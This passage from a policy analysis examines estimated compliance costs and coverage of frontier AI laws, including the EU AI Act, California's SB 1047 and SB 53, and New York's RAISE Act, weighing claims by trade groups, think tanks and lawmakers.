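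The group's conclusion is more secure for the largest models. Compliance costs for a 10^26 FLOP model would have to reach about €20 million, 14 times the estimate, to equal 1% of the investment. Errors in the estimates of salaries or evaluators' fees are unlikely to be that large. A delay could cost that much, but the group did not include the cost of delays, even for developers that fail their first evaluation. It also left out any security and data work that it regarded as existing practice. The Parliament's draft did not become law in that form, and the heavier duties in the final Act start at 10^25 FLOP.

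The choice of denominator also explains why the Commission's study and The Future Society's look so different. Renda and colleagues, who wrote the Commission's study, estimated a compliance cost of €29,277 for a high-risk system. The Future Society's estimate is 28 times as high in euros but about a thirteenth as high as a percentage.

### Rinehart's estimates from language models

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, opposed New York's RAISE Act in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025), while the bill was still before the legislature. He had several leading language models read the bill and estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year.

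He did not convert the hours into money. At an assumed $150 an hour, the total cost is small compared with the $500 million in yearly revenue above which most duties in the signed law apply.

| Period | Hours | Cost at $150 an hour | Share of $500 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1,070–2,810 | $160,500–$421,500 | 0.03%–0.08% |
| Each later year | 280–1,600 | $42,000–$240,000 | 0.01%–0.05% |

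If the developer paid outside lawyers $1,000 an hour for all 2,810 hours, it would spend $2.8 million, or 0.56% of that revenue. The hours exclude auditors' fees, computing for tests and any later release, but they include work on the regular outside audits that the draft required and legislators later removed. The draft had no revenue threshold and covered models that cost $100 million or more to train. At $150 an hour, the highest first-year cost would be 0.4% of a $100 million training cost.

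Rinehart described the first-year burden as roughly one full-time employee, a modest cost for a company that trains frontier models. His better arguments against the bill, which do not depend on cost, are that the most promising safeguards, such as content filters and monitoring, operate outside the model, and that a developer that has passed an independent audit should not have to meet a separate standard of reasonableness.

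#### Comparison with official figures

Rinehart had tried the method earlier, in the article for the American Enterprise Institute that also described California's estimate for risk assessments. He told ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and compared their answers with government estimates for two other rules. These were the Commerce Department's proposed quarterly reporting rule for developers of advanced models and California's rule on automated decisions, which requires businesses to tell consumers when software makes important decisions about them and to let them opt out.

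| Rule, first year | Official estimate (hours per firm) | ChatGPT | Claude | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US reporting rule | 333 | 280 | 1,140 | 380 |
| California's automated-decision rule | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–640 | 480–730 |

The table's first-year estimates give only mixed support to Rinehart's conclusion that officials systematically underestimate costs. ChatGPT's figure for the reporting rule was lower than the official one, and its range for California's rule was mostly below the official range. Grok's figure for the reporting rule was within 14% of the official one. The estimates for later years of the California rule support his conclusion more consistently. Officials estimated 36 to 108 hours a year, and even ChatGPT's range was 40 to 150.

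The official figure of 333 hours per company is uncertain because it assumes that the rule would cover 15 companies, and the department had expected between zero and 15. If five companies shared the same total, each would have 1,000 hours, close to Claude's answer. Peko Wan, the chief executive of Pundi X, told a trade publication that the rule could cost a company $570,000 to $815,500 a year. At $150 an hour, that would be more than ten times the official hours. Pundi X helps shops accept cryptocurrency and is not a frontier developer, so Wan's estimate did not come from experience with such reports.

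Official paperwork estimates have a poor record. According to Rinehart's article, the US Government Accountability Office reviewed 200 of them in 2018 and found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours. Officials can therefore err in either direction, and when a language model's estimate differs from theirs, the difference does not show which is wrong. The models' estimates were not based on observing any company, and their training data may have included some of the forecasts they were supposed to check.

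*The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* (Rinehart, 2025) applied a more elaborate version of this method to AB 1018, a California bill on automated decisions. Four models estimated ten-year costs per firm that ranged from $620,000 to $8.3 million, a 13-fold difference. Each model also set the wage rates for its own estimate, which ranged from $65 to $250 an hour. Grok's stated mix of staff works out at about $80 an hour, but its calculations used $65 and $70. Rinehart then multiplied the costs per firm by the number of California businesses in the affected industries and got totals that could reach trillions of dollars. He acknowledged that these totals were sure to be too high because the industry categories included many businesses that the bill would not regulate.

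He took the disagreement among the models as a sign that the laws are unpredictable, but it could equally mean that the models are bad at this task. Testing the method on an older rule whose costs researchers have measured would help separate the two explanations. Until then, the figures are best treated as a rough upper limit on paperwork costs, and that limit is low for the RAISE Act.

### Figures from trade groups

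The most widely repeated recent industry estimate of the cost of complying with the AI Act is €3.3 billion a year, from DIGITALEUROPE's *The Executive Brief* (2025). The estimate assumes that the Act covers 10% of AI products. A footnote cites the 2021 study as the source. DIGITALEUROPE is a trade association that represents 108 large companies and 41 national associations, and it wants the EU to cut reporting obligations by half.

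The trade group's figure of €3.3 billion is the higher of two estimates by Renda and colleagues for the entire world in 2025. It is the amount firms would pay if a tenth of all AI systems worldwide had to meet the European requirements. The corresponding range for the EU is €347 million to €726 million, so the trade group's figure is at least 4.5 times the study's estimate for Europe. Adding certification raises the higher EU figure to about €1.5 billion, still less than half of €3.3 billion.

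The €3.3 billion figure was still in use in 2026. Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), in *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, called it an estimate by DIGITALEUROPE, which she heads. Digital Watch's *DIGITALEUROPE urges changes to EU AI Act rules for industry* repeated it in the same form. Neither article mentions that the number was five years old and covered the whole world. The headline of Bonefeld-Dahl's article also used the Center's €31 billion figure, which her text never mentions.

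In March 2026 more than 40 trade associations signed DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026), a letter asking EU lawmakers to delay the Act's deadlines and to regulate AI in industrial products through existing product laws. The letter says a small company could face up to €319,000 in initial costs, plus up to €150,000 a year after that. The €319,000 is the 2021 study's highest first-year total for a company of 50 people, which already includes running costs. A footnote credits it to the Commission's impact assessment, the same mix-up that Haataja and Bryson criticized in 2021. The letter also attributes the €150,000 to the Commission's analysis, but that figure is about twice the €71,400 a year that the study's expert allowed for a company of 100.

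The letter also cites an estimate of €600,000 in initial costs, including certification and staff. It comes from a 2025 study for the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute, which belongs to a venture-capital firm. According to DIGITALEUROPE, the estimate reflects real costs missing from the 2021 figures: about €100,000 a year for compliance staff, over €200,000 for outside certification and 10% to 20% of managers' time.

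Bonefeld-Dahl breaks the sum down differently, into €300,000 in annual operating costs, more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for staff. These add up to €600,000, but the operating costs are annual, and the letter describes the staff cost as annual too, so much of the "initial" cost would recur every year. Certification and staff together also come to €300,000, the same as the operating costs, so the same money may be counted twice. Certification and managers' time are real costs, and the study behind the figure may explain the sum, but the two industry texts do not.

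Trade groups are well placed to collect evidence that nobody else has, and these documents include some of it. DIGITALEUROPE surveyed 109 of its members in October 2024 and found that their total compliance costs had risen 13% in five years. This is a measurement, but it is self-reported, covers every sort of regulation and predates the AI Act's main duties. DIGITALEUROPE also reports in its brief that one health technology firm employs ten people full-time to comply with NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity law, and that an IT consultancy with 2,300 employees has a team of seven for the same purpose. The brief has no comparable staff count for the AI Act.

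For the AI Act, the groups offer individual cases. Bonefeld-Dahl describes a manufacturer whose machines kept stopping at night when animals set off the safety barriers. The company developed an AI camera that could tell people from other objects, but abandoned the project after looking at the Act's requirements. If the account is accurate, the cost was the value of the lost production, which an estimate of paperwork hours would not include. She doesn't name the company or give any amounts, so an outsider can't check whether the Act was the only reason.

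In another case, a car company's employees build more than 300 small AI applications a week on an internal platform. The company fears that each application could count as a new general-purpose model that needs its own documentation. The problem is legal uncertainty, and a clear ruling from regulators could remove most of it.

### Measured and assumed costs

The table separates observations and reports from analysts' assumptions. It includes Wu and Liu's account of the city pilot for PerceptIn's self-driving vehicles because they reported money spent.

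| Source and figure | Measured or reported | Assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Renda and colleagues: €29,277 a year per high-risk system | Average wages, market prices for security tests | Hours per task, business-as-usual share, 10% of systems covered |
| Renda and colleagues: €193,000–€330,050 for a quality system, then €71,400 a year | Certifiers' prices, one expert's experience with medical devices | That AI companies would pay the same |
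| Mueller: €31 billion over five years | Nothing new | Every AI system covered, no business-as-usual share |
| The Future Society: 1.34% and 0.07% of investment | Advertised salaries, hardware prices, fees in other industries | Staff months, length of evaluations, failure rates, no delay |
| Rinehart: 1,070–2,810 hours, then 280–1,600 a year | Nothing | All hours, taken from language models |
| DIGITALEUROPE: €3.3 billion a year | Nothing new | Everything in the 2021 study, applied to the whole world |
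| DIGITALEUROPE: compliance costs up 13% in five years | Answers from 109 member companies | Nothing, but the figure covers all regulation |
| Wu and Liu: 400 staff-days and $200,000 for one pilot | The company's own spending, as its executives report it | Nothing, but the case predates the AI Act |

No row gives a cost measured after a frontier safety rule took effect. The industry figures from March 2026 appeared after SB 53 and the EU's duties for general-purpose models had taken effect, but they concern the high-risk regime and reuse older estimates. Frontier developers now have the records needed for an ex post estimate: the hours staff spent on each framework and incident report, the invoices from outside evaluators, and the dates each model was ready and released. To find the cost of the rule itself, an analyst would also need the same records from before it applied.

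## What did opponents of California's SB 1047 say it would cost, and were they right?

Opponents of SB 1047 said it would expose AI developers to prison, hold them to standards no one could meet, give a new agency open-ended powers and drive companies out of California. Some of these claims were false. Others concerned real faults in the text, several of which the legislature corrected in August 2024.

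Whether each claim was right depends on when it was made, because the bill kept changing. The state Senate passed it in May. In June an Assembly committee rewrote much of it, and the committee's analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), shows the old and new wording together. Lawmakers amended the bill again in August and passed it at the end of that month.

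Some opponents criticized wording that had already been removed from the bill. On 6 August, the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA, 2024) objected that developers would have to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that a model had a hazardous capability. Lawmakers had dropped that phrase by 5 June, and the committee removed the term "hazardous capability" later that month.

### Prison and lawsuits

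The June version of the bill required a senior officer to certify each year, under penalty of perjury, that the developer was complying. The startup accelerator Y Combinator wrote that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software." Wiener (2024), the senator who wrote the bill, quoted that line in his reply of 1 July and called it categorically false. He was right, because perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath, so an honest prediction that turns out wrong is not perjury. Brookings adds that prosecutors rarely bring perjury charges and win even fewer.

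The venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has stakes in nearly 100 AI companies, had said more cautiously that the bill would create criminal liability "in some cases". That was true, but the firm left out that those cases were deliberate lies to the state. It made a better argument in a letter of 2 August (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024). It argued that the officer would have to swear to judgments about which disasters a model might cause and how likely the safeguards were to fail. Lawyers would therefore advise listing every conceivable risk, which would cost money and make the document less useful. This is a reasonable prediction of how a cautious company would behave, whether or not anyone ever went to prison.

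The firm added that startups would struggle to pay for this advice because they spend most of their money on computing. It cited an article about the losses of OpenAI, which is not a typical startup.

The two sides also disagreed about civil lawsuits. Wiener argued that injured people could already sue any developer for negligence, and that the attorney general could sue under the bill only if a developer skipped its safety evaluation or precautions and a catastrophe followed. Andreessen Horowitz correctly replied that the bill would create new liability. The June text allowed a fine of up to 10% of a model's development cost, excluding labor, for a first violation. According to the committee's summary, damages and shutdown orders required harm or an imminent threat, but fines did not. Lawmakers extended that requirement to fines in August.

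One of the opponents' best points was that a developer could have broken the law by taking too little care even if nothing went wrong, and would have learned how much care was enough only when a court decided. The argument for such a duty is that a fine after a mass-casualty attack comes too late, and that a bankrupt company might not pay it. Both arguments are sound, so lawmakers had to choose between a more predictable law and one that could be enforced earlier.

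### Standards no one could meet

The June text required a safety protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Andreessen Horowitz complained that the bill explained this phrase only by saying it did not mean full or practical certainty. The complaint was fair, because a developer could not tell from the text how much testing was enough.

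Opponents often went further. Lovely's *Lies and deception* quotes Andreessen Horowitz as saying that developers would have to prove their models "can't possibly be used" for the listed harms, a reading the bill's text ruled out. Lovely made a smaller mistake in claiming that the bill had only ever asked for reasonable assurance. A marked-up version from the California Legislature shows that "reasonable assurance" replaced an older test, under which a developer had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability to qualify for an exemption.

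The California Chamber of Commerce also argued that this "limited duty exemption" required developers to decide whether a model was harmless before training it, which they could find out only by training it. The Chamber concluded that the bill would prevent companies from training frontier models at all. The committee agreed that the order of steps was confusing. But the exemption was optional, and a developer without one could train its model under the bill's full set of precautions.

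The committee abolished the exemption, and Wiener accepted the change at the hearing, according to CalMatters. This removed the puzzle, but also a cheaper compliance route for developers whose models were plainly harmless. *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, a page from the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, describes the test for the exemption as something every developer of a covered model must affirm, which was wrong even under the old text.

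Y Combinator claimed that courts could apply the bill to "pedestrian software" and to products such as Google's search algorithm. The bill defined artificial intelligence broadly, but its duties applied only to models above the computing and cost thresholds, so the claim was false for ordinary software.

Critics had a stronger case about missing standards. In May a coalition that included the software trade group SIIA (2024) objected that developers would have to follow "industry best practices" that nobody had yet defined. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* reported a similar complaint from Meta about "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist". The bill did require developers to implement such guidance until June, when the committee changed this to a duty to consider it.

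In August, Lofgren (2024), a member of Congress from California, sent Wiener her own objections. Wiener (2024) conceded in his 11 August reply that NIST, the federal standards agency, had not issued final guidance on dangerous misuse of models, but he pointed to a detailed draft. He argued that lawmakers who waited for complete standards would never legislate. Developers could have worked from a draft, though less confidently than from a settled standard.

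### A new agency with open-ended powers

The June text would have set up a Frontier Model Division to accredit auditors, issue guidance, charge fees and, from 2027, change the computing thresholds. One critic, quoted by Brookings, claimed the Division would have "police powers" to jail developers. It would have had no such powers, though it could have advised the attorney general, who alone could bring cases.

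Andreessen Horowitz was also wrong to say that the bill put no requirements or guardrails on how the Division changed the thresholds. The new thresholds had to reflect the scientific literature and accepted standards, and apply to the models that posed the greatest risk. The Division had to consider federal thresholds and comments from industry, academics and open-source developers. Only the legislature could change the $100 million minimum for newly trained models.

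Some discretion could also have helped developers. The committee noted that models trained with 10^26 FLOP might turn out to be harmless within a few years, and the Division could then have raised the threshold and released their developers from the rules.

### Shifting thresholds and modified models

Wiener said the bill would cover only large laboratories, because a model had to cost over $100 million to train. Andreessen Horowitz replied that startups routinely spend that much, and cited several that had raised more than $100 million from investors. But the bill counted only the market price of the computing power used to train a single model, not a startup's total spending, and the training also had to use more than 10^26 FLOP.

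The firm also said that at least three existing models were over the threshold. But it had compared their total training compute with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, a lower figure that applied only to fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), and only if the original model was already covered. Wiener wrote in July that no publicly released model had reached 10^26 FLOP, the threshold for initial training.

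Andreessen Horowitz predicted that progress in computing would soon bring many startups under the bill, and Engine (2024), a startup advocacy group, made a similar argument about falling costs. For newly trained models, falling prices would have had the opposite effect, because a model had to pass both tests. If the price of computing halved, a training run that once cost $100 million would cost $50 million and fall outside the bill. The committee warned that the legislature might one day have to lower the dollar figure for this reason. Companies with growing budgets could still have come under the bill, but only if they spent $100 million on computing for one model.

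The prediction was right about fine-tuning, for which the June text set no minimum cost. If 10^26 FLOP cost $100 million, reaching the fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP would cost $30 million. After a tenfold fall in prices it would cost $3 million, and a fairly small company could have become subject to all of the bill's duties. The Division could also have lowered the threshold.

Andreessen Horowitz wrongly claimed that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law. Below that threshold, the original developer stayed responsible for the modified copy, and the company that made the changes had no duties as a developer.

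The committee doubted that any original developer could guarantee the safety of a model that others had changed so much. It noted that OpenAI had trained GPT-4, the model then behind ChatGPT, on about 13 trillion tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), according to leaked specifications. OpenAI had also said that 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, were enough to start changing a model's behavior. That is one 65-millionth of the original amount, but responsibility would have passed to the new developer only if it used about 30% as much computing as the original training.

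The bill's supporters could reply that the original developer is best placed to test how easily others can undo its safeguards. Brookings notes that people could strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, so developers could foresee the danger. The objection still partly stands, because foreseeing a change doesn't let a developer prevent it once others have a copy of the model. This objection mattered most to companies that let anyone download their models. Mozilla (2024), writing with EleutherAI and Hugging Face, asked Wiener for changes to protect them.

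Critics also objected to the duty to build in a shutdown capability, which they called a "kill switch". Wiener said a recent amendment had made it "crystal clear" that the duty ended when a model left the developer's possession. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that the phrase "controlled by a developer" limited the duty only for modified or copied versions, not for the covered model itself. The firm was right about the wording, and Brookings accepts that the text could have caused confusion. The firm also claimed that every model would need a kill switch, because a developer cannot know before training whether a model will be covered. That claim was weak, because developers plan how much computing they will buy and know roughly what it will cost.

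### Companies leaving the state

Y Combinator argued that the bill gave companies a "massive incentive" to leave because it would not burden firms outside California. Wiener replied that the bill applied to any developer doing business in the state, wherever its headquarters were. Andreessen Horowitz objected that the text contained no such rule, and the bill's definition of "developer" does not mention doing business in California. Courts would have had to settle how far the law reached. If Wiener was right, a company that moved its offices would still have been covered unless it also gave up its Californian customers.

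The evidence that companies would leave was thin. Andreessen Horowitz listed Apple, HP and Tesla, which had moved their headquarters or built large sites in other states years earlier. It also noted that Apple and Meta were withholding AI products in the European Union, but the article it cited about Apple concerned the EU's competition law for large technology companies. These examples show that firms respond to regulation in general, not that they would leave over a safety protocol. Wiener replied, just as generally, that firms always threaten to leave California and it never works out that way. Newsom vetoed the bill, so nobody could test either prediction.

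One study tried to put the claim in economic terms. Encina Advisors' *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024), published on the California Chamber of Commerce's website, concluded that substantial portions of the state's AI-related industries would shut down or leave. It also said that the loss was difficult to quantify, and did not estimate it. Instead it gave the size of what California already had:

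- The state received $17.6 billion in capital gains taxes in 2023, from all industries. The study calls this a 32% rise from $7.6 billion ten years earlier, but the correct figure is 132%.
- One research industry paid about $1.86 billion in state income tax. The industry employs 111,259 people and includes engineering and life-science laboratories as well as AI companies.

If 5% of those workers had left, the state would have lost about $93 million a year in income tax. The study offers no evidence for 5% or any other share. It also claims that the $100 million threshold was unclear, citing questions from an Andreessen Horowitz interview, such as whether researchers' salaries counted. The June text had already excluded salaries by counting only computing power.

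### What the August amendments changed

The table compares the June text with the final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

| Objection | June text | Final text | Did the change resolve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prison for officers | Certification under penalty of perjury | Signed statement, with civil liability for lying | Yes |
| Undefined standard | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care", with four factors for courts to weigh | Mostly |
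| Fines before any harm | Possible for a violation alone | Percentage fines only after death, injury, property damage or theft, or if there is an imminent threat to public safety | Mostly |
| New agency | Frontier Model Division | No Division; an existing agency writes the rules and a nine-member board approves them | Partly |
| Shifting thresholds | Division could change them; no minimum cost for fine-tuning | Agency updates them every year; fine-tuning must cost over $10 million | Partly |
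| Responsibility for modified models | Original developer answers for harms the model "enabled" | Original developer answers for harms the model "materially enabled" | Partly |
| Shutdown of models outside the developer's control | Unclear | Only models the developer controls | Yes |

"Reasonable care" is a familiar standard with centuries of court decisions behind it. Brookings judged that the change probably made the bill less rigorous but gave more legal certainty. The new limit on fines also removed much of the financial risk from the duty to act before any harm. Some remained because the attorney general could still ask a court for an order against a careless developer before anyone was hurt, as Zvi also notes in *Guide to SB 1047*. Brookings overstated the amendment's effect when it wrote that the attorney general could sue only once critical harm was imminent or had happened.

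The $10 million minimum protected small companies that fine-tune a covered model, but it made the clause on modified copies unclear. Read literally, the clause covers a lightly fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which would exclude almost all such copies. Lawmakers probably meant to include the others too. A developer's lawyers would have had to plan for both readings.

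Andreessen Horowitz's objection that auditors had no agreed measures of AI safety also held up. The bill required yearly audits from January 2026 but gave the state until January 2027 to issue the rules for them.

Anthropic, which would have been subject to the bill, changed its position. IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* reported that many of the amendments followed Anthropic's suggestions, though lawmakers did not accept them all. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Newsom about the bill, saying "we believe its benefits likely outweigh its costs", Techyes reported.

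Other opponents did not change their position. OpenAI wrote that the bill would slow innovation and cause engineers to leave, and that the federal government should set the rules. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called the bill premature and said it duplicated federal work. Amendments could not have resolved the objection to state regulation itself. The trade group NetChoice (2024) also asked for a veto, citing "burdensome compliance costs" and uncertainty about which models the bill covered. By then, that uncertainty mostly concerned the thresholds the state would set from 2027.

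### Newsom's veto

In his veto message of 29 September 2024, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He said this could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large system, without considering whether the system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) also described his concern as being about which models the bill covered.

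Newsom mentioned the danger of holding back innovation, but he did not argue that small firms could not afford to comply. His main objection was that the bill left out small but dangerous models. Opponents had complained that the bill might reach startups, and covering those models would have reached more of them, so lawmakers could not have fully satisfied both Newsom and the opponents.

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a group of experts to propose a framework for frontier models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). SB 53 followed in 2025 and still focused on large models.

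### The kind of cost the letters described

Opponents' letters were mostly about legal uncertainty over what "reasonable assurance" meant, which models the bill covered, how the thresholds would move and what an officer could safely sign. Substantive costs came second, mainly for the shutdown capability, safety testing and outside audits. Administrative costs, such as the incident reports the Chamber of Progress complained about, came up less often. The amendment on shutdown addressed one objection by clarifying the text, without weakening the safety duties.

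None of the objections described here included an estimate of compliance costs in hours or dollars. Andreessen Horowitz called the duties expensive, and the NVCA wrote of an "outsized impact" on small teams. The NVCA's letter contains large numbers, including $159 billion of venture capital raised by Californian AI startups since 2020, but they describe the industry rather than the bill's effect on it. Supporters gave no estimate either. Wiener called the bill "light touch", and the committee said its requirements were "not onerous".

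The bill's thresholds imply a rough upper limit on the relative burden of each $1 million spent on lawyers, auditors and documents. That sum would have equaled 1% of the computing cost of a newly trained model at the $100 million minimum, and 10% for a model fine-tuned at the $10 million minimum in the final text.

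## Do frontier AI rules fall on startups, academics and open-source developers?

California's and New York's frontier rules place duties on almost no startups, academics or hobbyists, because these developers spend far too little on computing to reach the thresholds. The EU's rules reach smaller developers. Indirect burdens are more plausible, since a rule aimed at large companies could, for example, leave startups with fewer models to build on. Opponents have produced little evidence that this has happened.

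Opponents of SB 1047 made this claim often. Midha (2024), then a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, predicted in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* that most startups would have to relocate and that open-source AI research in the United States would be "completely crushed". The firm calls the startups it speaks for "Little Tech". In 2025 the Chamber of Progress called New York's RAISE Act "an eviction notice for New York's 9,000 AI startups", as quoted in Zvi's *RTFB*, a blog post supporting the bill.

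### Who owes what

The table applies the four sets of rules to four developers. It assumes that 10^26 FLOP costs $100 million, so $1 million buys 10^24 FLOP. The SB 1047 column follows AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a copy of the bill's final text.

| Developer | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | EU rules for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
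| Seed-stage startup that trains a language model for $1 million and sells access to it | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Technical documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data |
| University lab that trains a similar model | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing for research before release; the startup's duties if it puts the model on the market, with less documentation if the model is open source |
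| Hobbyist who fine-tunes an open model for $500 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Company that trains a model above 10^26 FLOP | If the computing cost over $100 million: safety protocol, shutdown capability, yearly audit, incident reports | Short report on each model, incident reports, whistleblower protection; safety framework and risk summaries above $500 million in revenue | Short report on each model, incident reports; framework, risk summaries, ownership filing and fees above $500 million in revenue | The startup's duties, plus evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports and security |

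The EU column differs because the basic European duties start at a much lower level of computing. The European Commission defines a general-purpose model as one that took over 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. At the table's price, that much computing costs about $100,000, which many startups and some university labs can afford. The Act excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release, as Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) explains.

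A hobbyist who slightly modifies a frontier model would not become a frontier developer under SB 53. The law's computing threshold counts later modifications as well as the original training, but it defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much computing themselves, according to the California State Assembly. In the EU, the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a person who modifies a model as its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used for the original training.

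Universities fall outside the American laws because of their budgets, and New York also exempts academic research. Gluck notes that California's SB 53 has no such exemption. A private university with billions in yearly revenue would probably count as a large developer there if it ever trained a model above 10^26 FLOP. SB 1047 applied to private persons and nongovernmental organizations, so it apparently would not have covered the University of California, which is public.

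The laws differ most for a startup whose investors can pay for a model above 10^26 FLOP. SB 1047 would have imposed all its duties on such a company, whatever its revenue, if the computing power cost more than $100 million. Under SB 53, the company must publish its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. It must also report incidents and protect whistleblowers, but Gluck notes that the law's civil penalties for missing documents and reports apply only to large developers. In the EU, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the systemic-risk threshold, or of learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. It can argue that the model should not be classified as posing systemic risk.

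The American Innovators Network was right that the original RAISE bill also covered some distilled models, which are trained to imitate a larger model, with a cost threshold of only $5 million. But Zvi read the bill's duties as applying only to developers that had spent a combined $100 million on computing for training, so a startup whose only project was a $5 million distilled model would have had no duties under it. The network was wrong that all of a startup's research spending would count toward the $100 million, because the bill counted only computing, at market price. The amended law takes its definition of a frontier model from SB 53 and has no separate rule for distilled models.

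### How many developers are above the thresholds

In mid-2025, the research organization Epoch AI listed 33 publicly known models that took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. This is the most recent count that names individual models. The models came from 12 developers, mostly large companies such as Google, OpenAI and Huawei, but also the startups Mistral and Inflection. None of the developers was a university.

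Only two of the models were above the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI was confident about xAI's Grok-3, but called its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 speculative. Epoch AI often had to infer a model's training compute from its test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It also found 22 other models that might exceed 10^25 FLOP.

These counts are now well out of date. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 (range 10 to 80) and 235 by 2030. If developers average as many models each as on the 2025 list, 30 models would come from about 11 developers. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts 103 to 306 models above the EU's threshold by the end of 2028.

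Many more developers are likely to be above the EU's lower threshold. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP in May 2025, although some may not generate language. In August 2026 the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models, with extra questions for those whose models carry systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Huxiu reported that more than 30 companies received one. The Commission has not published the full list, so outsiders can't tell how many of the recipients are small.

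### The EU's high-risk regime does reach small firms

The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems do fall on small firms. Article 2, as given in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026), covers any provider that puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever it is based, and sets no minimum size.

The AI Act's high-risk duties have not started. The European Commission's July 2026 announcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, gives new start dates of December 2027 for most high-risk systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Since August 2026, small firms with a chatbot have had a lighter duty to tell users that they are dealing with an AI.

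### Would large developers stop releasing open weights?

Many startups build on models that other companies have paid to train. Some developers release open models, publishing the weights (the numbers that training produces) so that anyone can run or modify the models. Engine argued that open models spare startups the most expensive work, and that SB 1047 would discourage developers from offering them. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities that promotes open AI, warned that startups would lose access to advanced models and depend more on proprietary ones. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* conceded that the bill would not ban any existing open model, but predicted "a gradual legislated phasing out of open-source AI near today's frontier."

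SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a modified copy would cause a catastrophe. Developers can't control copies that people have downloaded, so their lawyers might have advised keeping the weights private. Newsom vetoed the bill, so nobody knows how often this would have happened.

SB 53 weakens this incentive because it requires developers to describe how they handle catastrophic risks but doesn't set a standard that a release must meet. Developers must report only the incidents they discover, so they don't have to monitor every copy of an open model. Three trade groups still asked lawmakers to state that a developer's duties end when an unaffiliated company substantially modifies the model. In New York, Governor Hochul's signing memo addressed part of the same problem by allowing a developer that reports an incident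 with a model modified by someone else to explain what it doesn't know, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

The EU's rules create a stronger incentive to keep weights private, because their relief for open-source models doesn't cover models with systemic risk. The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) reports that providers of such models must protect them against theft and misuse. Preventing misuse is much harder once anyone can modify the model. By Epoch AI's estimates, the rules for systemic-risk models apply to large open models such as Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B.

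Developers have continued to release capable open models. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight model in its cyber index matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. By then the EU's duties for general-purpose models had applied for over a year and SB 53 for nine months. This is only weak evidence that the rules had no effect, because the leading open model, GLM-5.3, comes from the Chinese company Z.ai, and American or European companies may have held back models that nobody has heard about. But Engine, the AI Alliance and R Street's coalition did not name any developer that planned to withhold its weights because of a safety law.

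If a developer withheld a model because its tests had found a serious danger, startups would lose access to a useful model, but the rule would have worked as intended. The loss counts against the rule mainly when the withheld model is safe.

### Would cheaper computing bring small firms under the rules?

Midha argued that 10^26 FLOP was a bad threshold because algorithms improve and computing gets cheaper. He said models trained with far less computing would soon match a 10^26 FLOP model, so the threshold "would quickly expand to cover many more models". His conclusion doesn't follow, because a model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP falls below the threshold however capable it is.

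R Street's coalition objected that, because training costs are falling, a company could train a model for just over $100 million and fall under SB 1047, while a competitor could train an equally good one for less six months later and avoid regulation entirely. That is a sound objection to a cost-based threshold, but it implies that the rule would cover too few developers rather than too many.

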